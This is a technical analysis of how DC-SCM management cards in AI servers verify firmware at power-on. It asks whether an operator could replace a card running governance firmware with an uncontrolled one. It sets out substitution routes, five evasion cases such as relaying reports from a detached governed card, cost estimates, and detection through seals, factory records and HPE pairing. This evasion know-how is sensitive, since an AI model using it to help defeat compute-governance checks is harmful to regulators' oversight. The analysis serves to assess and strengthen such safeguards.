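Two devices can also authenticate each other by sending messages over LTPI. For example, a tunnelled I2C bus could carry SPDM messages, and Lattice Semiconductor offers a video entitled "Device Attestation over LVDS Tunneling Protocol & Interface Specification (LTPI)". The proof of identity would come from keys in the two devices rather than from LTPI itself, and a host board that did not request this proof would still accept the card.

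### Signals that bypass LTPI

Securing LTPI itself would still leave much of the connection unprotected. Argus uses it only for GPIO signals, and its I2C buses and UART lines have their own contacts. So do several signals that matter more for a card swap:

- The presence signals show that a card is in the slot, but they are simple electrical connections and any card that fits can make them.
- The standby signals let the card switch on the host board's standby circuits and hold the board in reset. Argus also lists them among its LTPI signals, but they have separate contacts, presumably because the boards need them before the link is running.
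- QSPI supplies the boot firmware, and JTAG lets the BMC reprogram even the host board's end of LTPI.
- The signal from the lid switch goes from the host board to the card, so an uncontrolled card could ignore it.

Network traffic bypasses LTPI too, including any reports from governance firmware. If an operator fitted a card that sent no reports, the traffic on LTPI could look the same, leaving the logic chip on the host board with no sign that the reports were missing.

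## Which side checks the other when the server powers on

LTPI does not identify the management card, but a host board could in principle identify it at some other point in the start-up. Nguyen and colleagues list the 14 steps by which a server with an Argus card goes from no power to a running processor. In those steps, the host board checks only whether a card is fully in the slot. The card makes all the other checks. It verifies the firmware in its own storage, reads the identity of the host board, and only then enables the host board's power.

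### Power reaches the card first

An unplugged server has power only from its clock battery. When someone plugs the server in, its power supplies send 12 volts to an electronic fuse (eFuse), a chip on the host board that can pass power on or cut it off. The eFuse powers the management card only if one is present.

The eFuse detects the card through two contacts on the connector. The host board grounds one and connects the other to the eFuse, the board's logic chip and the processor's chipset. The signal directions in *OCP DC-SCM r2p1 v1p1 RC2-based HCC Type 1 Ver1p0* imply that the card joins the two contacts, which pulls the second one to zero volts. *DC-SCI Pin Definition* requires both to be short contacts, so they connect only when the card is almost fully inserted.

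This check is meant to prevent electrical damage. Nguyen and colleagues strongly encourage it but allow a host board to omit it, because a screw and an internal lock already hold the Argus card in place. The check gives the host board one bit of information, which is the same for every card.

Next, the card's voltage regulators start its BMC and root of trust. The card also sends power back through the connector to only one chip on the host board, the memory that holds the FRU record. The change log in *DC-SCI Pin Definition* shows that engineers added a contact for this supply on 30 June 2021 and added a 200-milliamp limit to its name three weeks later. The host board's other standby circuits stay off until the card enables them in step 8. A host board could check the card before then only if its designer had given the checking chip a separate supply.

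### The card checks its own firmware

In step 4, the root of trust checks its own firmware. It copies the firmware into internal memory, reads a public key from memory that the manufacturer wrote once at the factory, and uses that key to check the firmware's signature. The manufacturer encrypts the firmware before signing it, so the root of trust can reject an altered file before decrypting it.

In step 5, the BMC stays in reset until the root of trust has found a valid copy of the BMC's firmware. If both the main copy and the backup fail, the BMC never starts, and the server cannot continue because the later steps depend on the BMC.

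In step 6, the root of trust checks the firmware that starts the main processor. This firmware also has a backup copy, and the host board stays in reset unless one of the two copies passes. The root of trust repeats the relevant check whenever the BMC or the host resets, not only when someone plugs the server in.

These checks work well against an intruder who alters a file, but much less well against someone who replaces the card, because the firmware, the chip that checks it and the public key are all on that card. Suppose card A carries governance firmware signed for key A, and card B carries ordinary firmware signed for key B. If the operator copies B's firmware onto card A, the signature does not match key A, so the root of trust does not start the BMC. If the operator instead puts card B in the slot, its root of trust uses key B and all three checks pass. The checks use nothing stored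 on the host board. A server's processor may have its own boot check, with a key fused into the chip, but that check is not part of the Argus sequence.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the Argus root of trust complies with the Open Compute Project's secure boot specification. The specification requires each component to store a root-of-trust public key securely and use it to check the signature on its firmware. The Open Compute Project explains in the specification that cloud providers cannot rely on purchase agreements or attestation alone to ensure the integrity of what they buy. The requirements protect the buyer from a bad supplier or an intruder. A card that accepted only its owner's firmware could meet all of them.

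### What the FRU record contains

By the end of step 6, the card has verified that the boot firmware is genuine, but not that it suits this host board. Correctly signed firmware for a different board would also have passed. In step 7, which is compulsory, the BMC therefore starts far enough to read the host board's FRU record over an I2C bus.

The general format of such records comes from IPMI, an older standard for managing servers, and Intel publishes the definition. One memory chip can hold several types of record. The type that the Open Compute Project defined for DC-SCM has the following layout, with bytes numbered from zero:

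| Bytes | Field | Value for revision 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Record type | C1 (hexadecimal) |
| 1 | Format version, and a flag for the last record | Depends on the chip's contents |
| 2 | Length | Depends on the record |
| 3–4 | Checksums for the contents and for the header | Calculated |
| 5–7 | Manufacturer number | 7F A6 00 (hexadecimal) |
| 8 | Version of this record layout | 1 |
| 9–10 | DC-SCM revision | 2.0 |
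| 11 | DC-SCM version | 1.0 |
| 12–13 | LTPI revision | 1.0 |
| 14 | LTPI version | 1.0 |
| 15 | DC-SCM type | 0, meaning no defined type |
| 16–31 | Reserved | FF (hexadecimal) in every byte |
| 32–63 | Maker's own data | Board identifier, type and so on |

(Nguyen and colleagues start the last field at byte 31, but the 16 reserved bytes before it already occupy that position, so 32 is presumably what they meant.)

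The manufacturer number is stored with its least significant byte first. In the usual order it is 00A67F, or 42,623 in decimal. It belongs to the Open Compute Project, so it is the same whichever company made the board. The revision fields identify for the card which version of the standard the board follows, so they are also the same on every board built to that version. Only the maker's own data can distinguish one model of host board from another. The OpenBMC firmware on Argus also uses the board's product name, which is stored elsewhere in the FRU data.

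The card uses this information to decide what to do next, such as updating the BMC's firmware or the configuration of the host board's logic chip. An accurate description is enough for these decisions.

### Why the record is not proof of identity

The checksums in the record detect damaged data. If the bytes that a checksum covers are *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>n</sub>, the checksum *c* is the number from 0 to 255 for which

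(*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>n</sub> + *c*) mod 256 = 0

Suppose a maker fills its 32 bytes with zeros except for a board number of 1. The contents from byte 5 onwards then add up to 4,410, and the checksum is 198, the amount needed to reach the next multiple of 256, which is 4,608. For board number 2, the total is 4,411 and the checksum is 197. As with the LTPI checksum, anyone who edits the data can recalculate it.

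A signature would be an improvement, and DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers, has considered one. Its *PMCI FRU Format and Access Proposal WIP v2* describes a file with a certificate number and a field that can hold either an integrity check or a signature. A valid signature would show who wrote the data and that nobody had changed it since. But a memory chip returns the same bytes every time, so someone could copy the data and its signature into another chip. Proving identity requires a device that can answer a fresh challenge with a private key, as in the attestation exchange described earlier.

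The Open Compute Project separates identification from attestation in its document on management interfaces for GPU accelerators. The system first reads a FRU memory chip to identify the device. For attestation, the document specifies SPDM, a DMTF standard that lets one component authenticate another and request measurements of its firmware.

More recent work has added detail to the record but has not made it stronger evidence. Antmicro's method of matching a card to a host board uses a plug-and-play version, also driven by the Open Compute Project, in which a structured text file describes the board's internal layout. This should help one card work with many boards, but a copy of the file would describe the board just as well.

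Step 7 also lets the card authenticate the host board cryptographically. Nguyen and colleagues mark this as optional and do not specify the method, the keys or the response to a failure. HPE offers a similar feature to detect unauthorised replacement of the host board, according to its *Security management of DC-SCM*. The check might stop an operator from moving an approved card to a different server, but it would not stop them from fitting an uncontrolled card, because the card's own firmware performs the check and a different card could omit it.

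### When the card does not recognise the board

Linux normally needs a device tree, a file that lists the hardware it is running on. Argus falls back to a minimal configuration if the BMC does not recognise the FRU record or if Argus cannot find a device tree for the card's vendor. The minimal device tree describes the BMC chip but not the particular server around it.

In this mode an administrator can still open a text console or the server's screen remotely and install new firmware. The fans run at 80%, presumably because the BMC lacks the information needed to adjust them to the temperature.

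The specification is unclear about whether the server can start. In the power-on sequence, booting halts at this point, before the host board has standby power, but the minimal mode's listed functions include switching the host on and off and resetting it. The automatic sequence may stop but still allow an administrator to continue by hand. Alternatively, the BMC may accept power commands that have no effect until someone installs firmware that supports the board.

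An unrecognised record is therefore a compatibility obstacle rather than a security one for an operator who buys an unfamiliar card. The card's firmware contains the list of acceptable boards, so the supplier of an uncontrolled card could add the server's model to it. The host board has no list of acceptable cards in this sequence.

### How the card releases the host board

Once the compatibility check has passed, the remaining steps go quickly:

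- In step 8, the card raises a standby-enable signal, which switches on the host board's standby circuits.
- In step 9, the host board replies with a ready signal when their voltages are stable.
- In step 10, the card's logic chip releases the host board from reset.
- In steps 11 and 12, more of the connections between the boards become active, and the host board's logic chip enables the processor's chipset. The processor is still off.
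- In step 13, something requests that the server start, such as a press of the power button. The host board normally blocks the request until the BMC approves it.
- In step 14, the BMC gives its approval, and the host board's logic chip switches on the main power supplies in order.

Nguyen and colleagues mention the release from reset in both step 6 and step 10. The card's logic chip drives the connector's only contact for the release, so step 6 is probably the root of trust's permission and step 10 the actual release. In step 13, they state that "attestations" take place before the release, but they don't specify which component requests them or who verifies the answers.

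According to the April 2024 pin list, LTPI and the link that supplies the boot firmware become usable only at the stage that step 11 begins. A host board that identified its card over LTPI would therefore start after the card had finished its own checks. The board could still refuse the card then, because the processor has not started and the board's logic chip controls its power supplies. That chip could withhold the ready signal, or ignore the BMC's approval, until the card had proved its identity. The Argus sequence does not require this proof, so the chip responds to the same few signals whichever card sends them.

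The card still controls the host board's power after start-up. Argus has a "virtual reseat" function that imitates unplugging the card and plugging it back in. The card lowers the standby-enable signal, which makes every supply on the host board switch off or drain to below 5% of its normal voltage, then raises the signal to restore power. A checking chip powered by one of those supplies would also lose power, and would have to repeat its check after every virtual reseat to be of much use.

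On at least one AI server, ordinary BMC software controls the standby-enable signal. OpenBMC's start-up script for Catalina, a Meta server that uses Nvidia AI chips, sets the signal, using its DC-SCM name, and tests whether an HMC, Nvidia's separate controller for accelerator boards, is reachable. Catalina therefore appears to combine a DC-SCM-type card with Nvidia's accelerators, a combination that Nvidia's documentation leaves uncertain. The HMC test is a ping, a basic network message, so it shows only that some device is responding at the expected address.

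### Why the checks run this way

Any chain of checks has to start with a component that nothing earlier has checked. For a server's owner, the card is a sensible starting point because it holds the keys and the stored firmware, receives power first, and can work with several generations of host board. A designer who trusts the card will naturally have it check the host board, which someone might have altered or replaced.

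If the owner is the adversary, this choice starts the chain in a part the owner can remove. Making the card's checks stricter does not help, because a replacement card need not include them. The missing check would have to run on the host board, in an AI chip or outside the server.

### The same sequence in Project Tahoe

Kondapalli and colleagues give the same 14 steps for Axiado's Tahoe card, in almost the same words. Reading the FRU record is again compulsory, and cryptographic authentication of the host board is optional. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Axiado evidently copied the sequence. Three of Tahoe's steps cite sections 16.2.2 to 16.2.4, which describe the firmware checks in the Argus specification but do not exist in Tahoe's.

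On Tahoe, a single chip, the AX3000, combines the BMC, the root of trust and the TPM. It drives the standby-enable signal directly, whereas Argus sends that signal through the card's logic chip. The logic chip on Argus can check itself, but Tahoe's has no secure start-up in the current version, so an altered configuration could apparently go unnoticed there.

The AX3000 also contains a physically unclonable function, a circuit in which tiny manufacturing variations give each chip its own secret. Tahoe derives secret keys from it. A card with such keys could probably prove its identity if its maker certified them and the firmware could sign a challenge. But the host board doesn't request that proof at any step in the sequence.

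### What the base specification requires

Argus and Tahoe both claim to follow revision 2.0 of the DC-SCM base specification, including its power states and FRU record. If revision 2.0 required the host board to authenticate the card, every compliant card would need a way to authenticate itself, and the power-on sequence would be the obvious place to describe it. Neither design mentions one, which is good but indirect evidence that revision 2.0 has no such requirement.

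It is harder to tell from the two designs what the revision permits. Nguyen and colleagues exclude host board design and the handling of power-on errors from the scope of Argus. A host board maker could therefore add its own check of the card without contradicting the Argus specification, although an ordinary Argus card might then fail to start the server.

There is less evidence about revision 2.1. The Open Compute Project's March 2023 list of planned changes did not include authentication, although it did include unspecified corrections. The April 2024 pin list, which is labeled as both 2.1 and a release candidate of 2.2, shows the same signal directions as Argus. Standby-enable and reset go from the card to the host board, and only the ready signal goes from the host board to the card.

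But authentication would not need a new connector contact. Lattice Semiconductor's *Lattice Sentry 4.0 SCM and HPM CPLD Reference Design*, which supports revision 2.1, adds a two-way I2C channel for MCTP, a DMTF protocol that can carry SPDM messages. A host board with a suitable controller could use such a channel to challenge the card, and the card could use it to challenge the host board. Lattice presents the channel as an added capability and does not say that revision 2.1 requires its use for authentication.

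The host board therefore does not authenticate the card in the published Argus and Tahoe sequences, and revision 2.0 probably does not require it to. This finding does not extend to every product or to optional features in revisions 2.1 and 2.2. The wording of the specifications would settle those cases, and Open Compute Project's *Modular Hardware System* directs readers to the project's online Marketplace for the latest versions.

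## Whether an operator could fit a card without governance firmware

In the published power-on sequences, the host board starts for any management card that sends the right signals. An operator trying to avoid governance firmware would therefore need a card that works in the server but does not run that firmware. Such a card is harder to get for some servers than for others, and its usefulness to the operator depends on what the governance firmware does.

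Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a report on hardware that could guarantee how AI chips are used, list the DC-SCM card among several components that could hold the checking logic. They argue that the card has little effect on an AI chip's speed and already has access to data such as the board's power use, and that a data centre could easily replace the ordinary card with a governance version. The data centre could just as easily put an ordinary card back. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker may find add-on hardware easier to separate from the AI chip than built-in hardware.

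### Compatible, genuine and governed

A management card is compatible with a particular server if the server starts, stays cool and responds to management commands with the card installed. It is genuine if the company named on it made it, and governed if it is currently running the required governance firmware.

A card can have any of these properties without the others. If a workshop builds a working card from a published design and prints Lenovo's name on it, the card is compatible but not genuine. A card that Flex sells with ordinary OpenBMC firmware is genuine, and compatible with some servers, but not governed. An HPE card in a Dell server is still genuine but probably would not work. The counterfeit could even be governed if it ran an exact copy of the governance firmware. It would then send correct reports until its owner changed the firmware.

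The regulator needs the card to run governance firmware, but the start-up sequence tests only whether the card is compatible. A maker's certificate could correctly show that Flex made the card without showing which firmware it runs. An update can also replace governance firmware with firmware that lacks those controls, so evidence from last month may be out of date.

### The substitution argument

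The argument that a swap would work has four premises:

1. The operator can open the server and reach the card.
2. The operator can buy or build a compatible card that lacks the governance firmware.
3. The host board accepts any card that completes the discovery steps at power-on.
4. Nothing else in the server needs the governance firmware.

If all four are true, the operator can run the server ungoverned. It does not follow that nobody would notice.

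### Reaching the card

Operators have physical access to their servers, and manufacturers tell them how to remove the card. Nvidia's *DC-SCM Module Replacement* gives the steps for the DGX B300, an AI server with eight GPUs. A technician switches off the server, slides out the motherboard tray, removes the lid and one bay of network hardware, releases a latch and pulls out the card. After fitting the new card, the technician updates the system firmware and runs a health check. The procedure has no step for pairing the card with the host board. The firmware might do this automatically, but the technician does not need a code from Nvidia to complete the replacement.

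Lenovo publishes similar instructions for its SR680a V3, another eight-GPU server, in *Remove the system I/O board*. *System I/O board replacement (trained technicians only)* reserves the work for technicians certified by Lenovo's service division, but this rule does not physically prevent anyone else from doing it.

A sealed enclosure around the card would be a real obstacle to the operator, who can otherwise reach it. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures that show evidence of tampering or respond to it by disabling the AI chip. The enclosure could surround one chip, several chips in a tray or a whole rack. Sealing the tray would protect the card too, but someone would have to break the seal whenever a card failed.

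### Finding a card without the firmware

Several companies sell cards for other companies' servers. Flex supports servers with x86 or Arm processors and will add or remove components for a customer. Axiado (2023) promoted its SCM3000 cards as expanding interoperability with host boards. Axiado's *Smart Secure Control Modules (SCM)* (2024) lists one model, the SCM3004, for "NVIDIA MGX platforms". MGX is Nvidia's modular design for AI servers that other companies build, so independent card makers already serve the AI market. But MGX covers many different servers, and the listing does not show that the card would start any particular one.

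An operator could also have a card made from an open design. Three are available, and they differ in how much work they save:

- Nguyen and colleagues describe Argus as including the files needed to recreate it. Cloudflare's list of these files includes component positions and mechanical drawings, but not the copper layout that a circuit-board factory would need.
- Kondapalli and colleagues promise both design files and software for Tahoe. Since the design depends on Axiado's own AX3000 chip, Axiado could refuse to supply a suspicious buyer.
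- Antmicro's *Modular open source FPGA+SoC DC-SCM 2.1 reference design* (2025) describes two open-hardware boards. One is a small module with a processor from NXP and a programmable chip from Lattice. The other is the card that carries it, which has a place for the host's boot firmware.

According to *Open hardware DC‑SCM 2.1 OpenBMC FPGA LTPI DC-MHS*, Antmicro has published card designs for DC-SCM revisions 1.0 and 2.1 with chips from several suppliers, so no single chip company could cut off the supply. The operator would still need a manufacturer, components and working firmware, but manufacturing and components are ordinary purchases for a company that runs thousands of AI servers.

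Some makers supply their cards only with a server or as a repair part. In 2023 Lenovo told the Open Compute Project that the Argus card would reach the market inside a server. HPE sends a replacement if its support staff decide the old card has failed, according to a copy of an HPE notice on BugZero, a database of product defects. Nvidia also supplies replacements through its support service and requires the customer to return the failed card. XSNet, an Australian reseller, lists HPE's card separately in *HPE P76981-B21*, but it gives the stock status only as "Enquire", so the listing is weak evidence that anyone can buy one.

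Official spares might not help the operator, however many were available. If Nvidia had to provide governance firmware, its replacement cards would presumably arrive with it or receive it in the firmware update after installation. The operator would therefore need a card from a source not covered by that requirement.

The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States. If server makers responded by fitting governed cards only to exported servers, domestic servers would be a source of genuine, compatible cards without the firmware. Servers built before the rule took effect would be another source. Makers could close both sources by having every host board reject the older firmware, but this would impose the requirement on customers the bill does not cover.

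### Getting the server to start

Completing the discovery steps does not guarantee a working server. Two public demonstrations give some idea of how much more work a new card needs.

The more encouraging example for an operator involved the firmware company AMI, the chip maker ASPEED and the manufacturer Jabil. AMI (2023) announced that the three companies would replace Jabil's own card in a Jabil server with one designed by ASPEED and AMI. Jabil and ASPEED had developed their hardware independently. However, Jabil's Ed Bailey called the process "plug and recode", and AMI supplied tools to build and install firmware for the new combination. Jabil also took part, whereas the maker of a governed server would presumably refuse to help.

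The other is Antmicro's demonstration with an Intel host board, for which its engineers had to reconfigure the logic chips on both boards. According to Antmicro's *Improvements to DC-SCM 2.1 reference platform* (2026), they started from a reference LTPI design and sent only I2C and GPIO signals over the link. The demonstration did not include starting the main processor or supplying its boot firmware. An operator would need to do both, and would need to know how the host board's maker had arranged its signals.

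The BMC's firmware also has to suit the server. According to Antmicro, BMCs have historically needed custom software for every new server platform. Public code reduces this work for some machines. For example, OpenBMC already supports Catalina, Meta's server with Nvidia AI chips.

On many servers, the main processor checks its boot firmware against a key that the manufacturer has permanently fused into the chip. Intel calls this Boot Guard, and AMD calls it Platform Secure Boot. A card supplier does not have the matching private key, so it cannot write new boot firmware for these processors. But the signature covers only the firmware, not the card that stores it, so the server maker's signed firmware, which the operator already has, would still pass the check on a different card. The check would prevent a swap only if the signed firmware itself tested the card, because the operator could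 not remove that test without invalidating the signature.

The card's shape can also be a problem. Petrie and Aarne report that the card in Nvidia's NVL72 racks has the same electrical interfaces as the DC-SCM standard but is slightly smaller (they quote 10%). This resolves most of the doubt about whether the management modules in those racks are DC-SCM cards, but it also means that a standard card might not fit. Flex offers custom shapes, so a buyer could presumably order a card that fits.

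HPE's servers have the most obvious maker-specific barrier. After replacing the host board or the management card, an administrator has to bind the two together, and the first start can take about 30 minutes while they synchronise, according to another HPE notice on BugZero. The operator has the administrator's password, so they can easily bind an official HPE card. A card from another maker would lack HPE's binding function. It is unclear from HPE's instructions whether the host board would start with a card that cannot bind.

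Few of these obstacles exist for security reasons:

| Obstacle | Reason it exists | Effect on a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Different signal arrangements | Incidental: makers design their boards separately | Needs engineering for each model of host board |
| BMC firmware that does not know the board | Incidental: each server has different hardware | Needs new firmware, unless public code covers the server |
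| Non-standard shape | Incidental: a smaller card saves space | Needs a custom card |
| Long first start | Incidental: the boards have to synchronise | Causes a short delay |
| Boot key fused into the processor | Security: blocks altered boot firmware | Blocks new boot firmware but not the signed original |
| HPE's binding | Security: detects an unauthorised host board | Uncertain for another maker's card |
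| Parts and repairs through official support | Commercial: controls quality and stock | Makes official cards harder to get |

The two security features protect the owner from altered firmware or an altered host board. Neither was meant to stop the owner from changing the card.

The incidental obstacles cost money, but the operator pays most of it only once for each model of server. If the engineering costs *E*, the operator has *N* servers of that model, and each card costs *c*, then

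cost per server = *E* / *N* + *c*

If the engineering cost $2 million and each card cost $500, a smuggler with 20 servers would pay $100,500 per server, while a company with 5,000 would pay $900. These figures are illustrative, but an eight-GPU server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the swap would add little to the large company's costs. As host boards become more uniform, the engineering cost will fall and smaller operators will be able to afford a swap too.

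### Whether anything else needs the governance firmware

An ordinary host board needs the card to supply boot firmware, control the board's power and run the fans, but it doesn't need the card to send reports to a regulator. The last premise is therefore true of existing servers, though a designer could build a server for which it is false.

Petrie and Aarne describe modified firmware that would stop an AI chip from operating unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its authorisation. Auditors could make each renewal depend on evidence that the chip's past use had followed the rules. If that evidence had to come from the governance firmware on the card, removing the card would eventually stop the chips. The chip maker would have to cooperate, because the chip accepts only firmware that its maker has signed.

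The operator may also depend on the manufacturer for repairs and firmware updates, and risks losing access to both if it fits unapproved cards. That matters a great deal to a cloud provider with thousands of GPUs. Smuggled servers probably have no support contract, so their operators would not face this risk.

A well-funded operator could probably fit a card without governance firmware to a server that closely follows the published designs, because the remaining obstacles are mostly engineering problems. This is less certain for Dell and HPE servers. Their own firmware and security might block an unfamiliar card or might only make the work more expensive, and neither of the two demonstrations used a Dell or HPE machine.

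### Five test cases

Fitting another company's card is one way an operator could avoid governance firmware. A safeguard against it may do nothing about the other ways, so it helps to distinguish five cases.

In Case A, the operator replaces the original card with one from a different company, as in the AMI demonstration. This case needs the most engineering and should be the easiest to recognise, since the new card is likely to have different components, markings and keys.

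In **case B**, the operator fits a card of the same model that looks the same as the original but does not run the governance firmware. Flex supplies OpenBMC by default and can qualify other management software for the same card. Axiado (2024) says its SCM3003 supports both OpenBMC and third-party software. The hardware is already compatible, so the operator avoids most of the work in case A. However, the replacement's root of trust must accept the other firmware, and cards of the same model can hold different keys because the manufacturer writes keys for each customer.

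In **Case C**, the operator keeps the original card but replaces its firmware. The card, its serial number and its place in the server stay the same, so checking a lock or a list of serial numbers would not reveal the change. Signed firmware is the main defence, but it fails if the operator controls the signing key or if the card accepts an old version without the governance functions. Petrie and Aarne also warn that physical attacks can defeat signature checks on some devices. Regulators have to consider this case because an operator who cannot swap the card may try to change its firmware.

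In **case D**, the operator moves the original governed card out of the server but keeps it powered and connected, so that it continues to report. The card is genuine and its signatures are valid, but it no longer controls the server. Since the server cannot start with an empty slot, the operator also needs a replacement card from case A or B. Running a card outside its server is normal during development. Flex sells an adapter board for this purpose, and Antmicro has published an open design for one. Antmicro says a custom version could imitate some functions of a host board, so governance firmware could not safely assume that every host board it detects is real.

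**Case E: a swap reversed before inspection.** The operator uses an uncontrolled card between inspections and puts the original back before the inspector arrives, so the inspector finds a compatible, genuine and governed card. The operator needs enough warning to do this. If changing one card takes an hour, ten technicians need 100 hours to restore 1,000 servers, so a few hours' notice would be too short but two weeks would be plenty. Each change also means shutting down the server, which leaves a gap in its work and perhaps in its reports.

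### What the operator would gain

A swap is least useful against firmware that only sends reports, because the reports stop. A regulator who expects a daily message about a server's location or inventory can notice its absence from another country. One missing message proves little, since networks fail and servers need repairs. Suppose an honest server has a 1% chance of being silent on any given day, and each day is independent. The chance of three silent days in a row is then

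0.01<sup>3</sup> = 0.000001

or one in a million. Real faults often last for several days, so the true figure would be higher, but a server that stayed silent for a month would deserve a visit. Case D avoids this problem by keeping the reports coming. It is therefore a more serious threat to location reporting than a simple replacement.

A limit on power or performance is different because it acts on the server directly. If the card's firmware sets the limit, a replacement card can leave it unset, and the operator gains the extra performance immediately. Unless the governance firmware also sends reports, the regulator has no missing report to notice.

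Whether replacing the card defeats a licence depends on which component enforces it. If the card withholds the host board's power until it has checked a permit, replacing the card removes the restriction. Petrie and Aarne make a related point that software can provide evidence of how someone has used a chip but cannot stop them from running different software without the checks. If the AI chip itself requires a permit, the new card can start the server, but the chip will stop working once its current permit expires. If the regulator renews permits only after receiving reports from the governance firmware, the operator can use the server for at most the time left on the permit. That could be almost a month with a 30-day permit. A one-day permit would reduce it to less than a day, but a network fault of that length could then stop an honest operator's machines.

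## Detecting a swap through locks, records and pairing

To install an uncontrolled card, an operator has to remove the approved one. This can leave signs that the case was opened, a mismatch with the factory's list of parts, or a broken pairing between the card and the host board. Server makers designed most of these checks for the owner's benefit, so a regulator has to ask who keeps the evidence and who can change it.

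### Locks and lid switches

Nobody can pull an Argus card out of the back of a server without opening the server first. A rail inside the case holds the card, and a technician has to lift a tab on the rail and then undo a screw on the card's bracket to release it. Nguyen and colleagues say the lock is meant to prevent easy removal, whether accidental or deliberate. The lock has no key, so it would stop a passer-by behind the rack but not the owner.

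The lock forces people to open the lid, and a switch can detect this. The optional switch in Argus connects to a wire on the host board that normally stays at the clock battery's voltage, about 3.3 volts. Opening the lid pulls the wire low. The signal crosses the connector to the card, where the BMC or a small separate circuit records it. Because the clock battery powers this circuit, it works even when the server is unplugged.

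The record is therefore on the card that the operator wants to replace, and it leaves the server when that card is removed. Argus keeps the record in memory that needs constant power, and the battery is on the host board, so removing the card would also erase the record unless the card had another power supply.

The BMC in HPE's servers, called iLO (Integrated Lights-Out), logs each opening and closing of the lid. It can also send an alert by email or to a remote log server, according to HPE's security guide for Gen10 and Gen11 servers (HPE, 2024). Removing the card cannot erase an alert that has already been sent. But the alert normally goes to the owner, and it shows only that someone opened the lid, which technicians also do to replace memory.

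### Seals and inspections

A seal across the joint between the card and the host board does not depend on the card's electronics. Removing the card breaks the seal, and reinserting it does not mend the seal. The seal can therefore show that the card was removed in case E, in which the operator restores the original card before an inspection. The seal must be hard to copy, and the inspector needs a record of its number or pattern. A seal on the lid would be easier to check, but honest staff would break it during many ordinary repairs.

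Argus has no such seal. Its one tamper-proof screw holds the TPM module to the card, so the two can come out of the server together.

Without seals, an inspector has to judge the card by its appearance. That should be enough in case A, where the replacement is another company's card. In case B, where the replacement is the same model, the inspector can only compare its serial number with a list, and the operator may have copied the label. Neither appearance nor an intact seal helps in case C, where only the firmware changes.

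Inspectors do not have to look at every server. If an operator has swapped a share *p* of the cards in a large data centre, and inspectors check *n* servers at random, their chance of finding at least one swap is about

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5% of the cards have been swapped, checking 60 servers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.5% have been swapped, the chance falls to 26%. These figures assume that inspectors can recognise a swapped card and that the operator has not already put the originals back. Seals make both assumptions more reasonable. They would be especially useful under the Chip Security Act, because the periodic audits it allows need not be surprise visits.

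### Factory records

A factory record lists the parts a server contained when it left the manufacturer. HPE's version is the platform certificate, a signed list of the hardware and firmware in a format from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. iLO stores the certificate and does not let anyone change or delete it. When the server arrives, the customer can run an HPE tool that compares the certificate with the server's current state. If they differ, someone has to find out whether an approved repair or tampering caused the difference.

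HPE (2025) lists the same certificate in its user guide for iLO 7, which many Gen12 servers use. In Gen12 servers with a management card, iLO is on that card, so removing the card also removes the stored certificate. A regulator would therefore need a separate copy.

Dell's version is called Secured Component Verification. NCC Group's *Secured Component Verification* (2021), a review that Dell commissioned from the security company, covers the feature as it stood on Dell's 14th- and 15th-generation servers. The reviewers had design documents, source code and access to a working server. The process went as follows:

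1. After building the server, Dell ran a script on it that collected identifying details of its parts.
2. Dell signed the list and stored it in iDRAC, the server's BMC. The signed list also contained a public key whose private half was inside iDRAC.
3. Dell repeated the check before shipping the server.
4. On delivery, the customer started the server from a clean copy of an operating system and downloaded Dell's checking tool.
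5. The tool verified Dell's signature, made iDRAC prove that it held the private key, collected a new list of parts and reported any differences.

The tool checked iDRAC first because iDRAC supplied much of the information about the other parts. If someone had replaced the BMC with one from another server of the same model, the new BMC could have proved its own identity, but the comparison would have failed because its stored list described the other server's parts.

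NCC Group judged the design strong and thought an attacker would find it hard to compromise the components it relied on. However, only iDRAC and the TPM could prove their identities cryptographically, and only iDRAC's identity was in the signed list. For most other parts, the tool had to rely on details such as serial numbers. NCC Group expected this to improve as component makers added attestation. It also recommended better protection against devices that read or write the server's memory directly, and clearer instructions for customers.

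These findings are more than five years old and concern iDRAC9. Dell's servers with DC-SCM cards use iDRAC10, so the details may have changed.

The larger difficulty for governance is that the operator running the check may be hiding a swap. NCC Group considered an attacker with brief access to the server during shipping. There, the customer is honest, supplies the clean operating system and wants to know the result. A dishonest operator could alter the software that produces the report, or submit a report from a different server.

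An inspector could bring the operating system and the tool instead, along with a copy of the original certificate. This would give the operator less opportunity to falsify the result. Much of the list would still come from the BMC, however, so the inspector would have to rely mainly on the BMC's proof that it holds the right key. That proof would not reveal the swap in case E, because the original card would be back in place with its key.

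Honest repairs also cause mismatches, so a regulator would have to compare each mismatch with repair records. According to HPE's iLO 7 guide, several of a server's factory-issued identities become invalid when someone replaces its board, and nobody can replace them outside the factory. Their loss would be lasting evidence that someone had replaced the board, but would not show whether it was a repair or a swap.

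### How HPE pairs a card with a host board

Pairing is a check between the two boards, so it does not need a parts list. HPE calls this binding and uses it on at least six Gen12 models, including the DL380a GPU server. HPE describes it as a trust relationship that lets the system detect an unauthorised host board. iLO checks the host board every time the server starts and logs any failure.

Someone has to pair the boards again after replacing either one. HPE's page for software developers says that a new host board also requires a new card, but a 2025 HPE support notice tells customers to pair the new host board with the existing card. The notice makes an exception for servers with the older iLO 6 if nobody can find the login details. HPE then sends a new card, which comes with its own login.

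The developer page gives the procedure for Redfish, a standard way to manage servers over a network:

1. The administrator logs in with an account that has both the Administrator role and a privilege called Recovery Set. The login for a new card is printed on a tag that comes with it.
2. The administrator makes sure that the server's security jumper is "disabled or powered off". HPE's DL320 Gen12 has a switch that turns off iLO's security, and the instruction presumably means that this override must not be active.
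3. The administrator sends the command `RebindHPM`, which needs no further data.
4. The administrator requests the host board's authentication status, which should be `Success`.
5. Someone disconnects the server's mains power and reconnects it.

The command can fail because the account lacks the privilege or iLO is in the wrong security state. Running it does not require a code from HPE or anyone else's approval.

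The first start after a replacement is slow, taking about 30 minutes. According to an HPE advisory (2025), the card and host board synchronise during this start without any action by the administrator. The delay does not appear to be a security check.

### What happens with an unpaired card

A server can start with an unpaired HPE card. In its DL320 Gen12 service guide, HPE (2026) tells the technician to install the new card, reconnect the power, switch on the server and only then pair the boards. One of the three pairing tools is the boot firmware's setup menu, which runs on the main processor, so an unpaired card must let the processor start at least far enough to show that menu.

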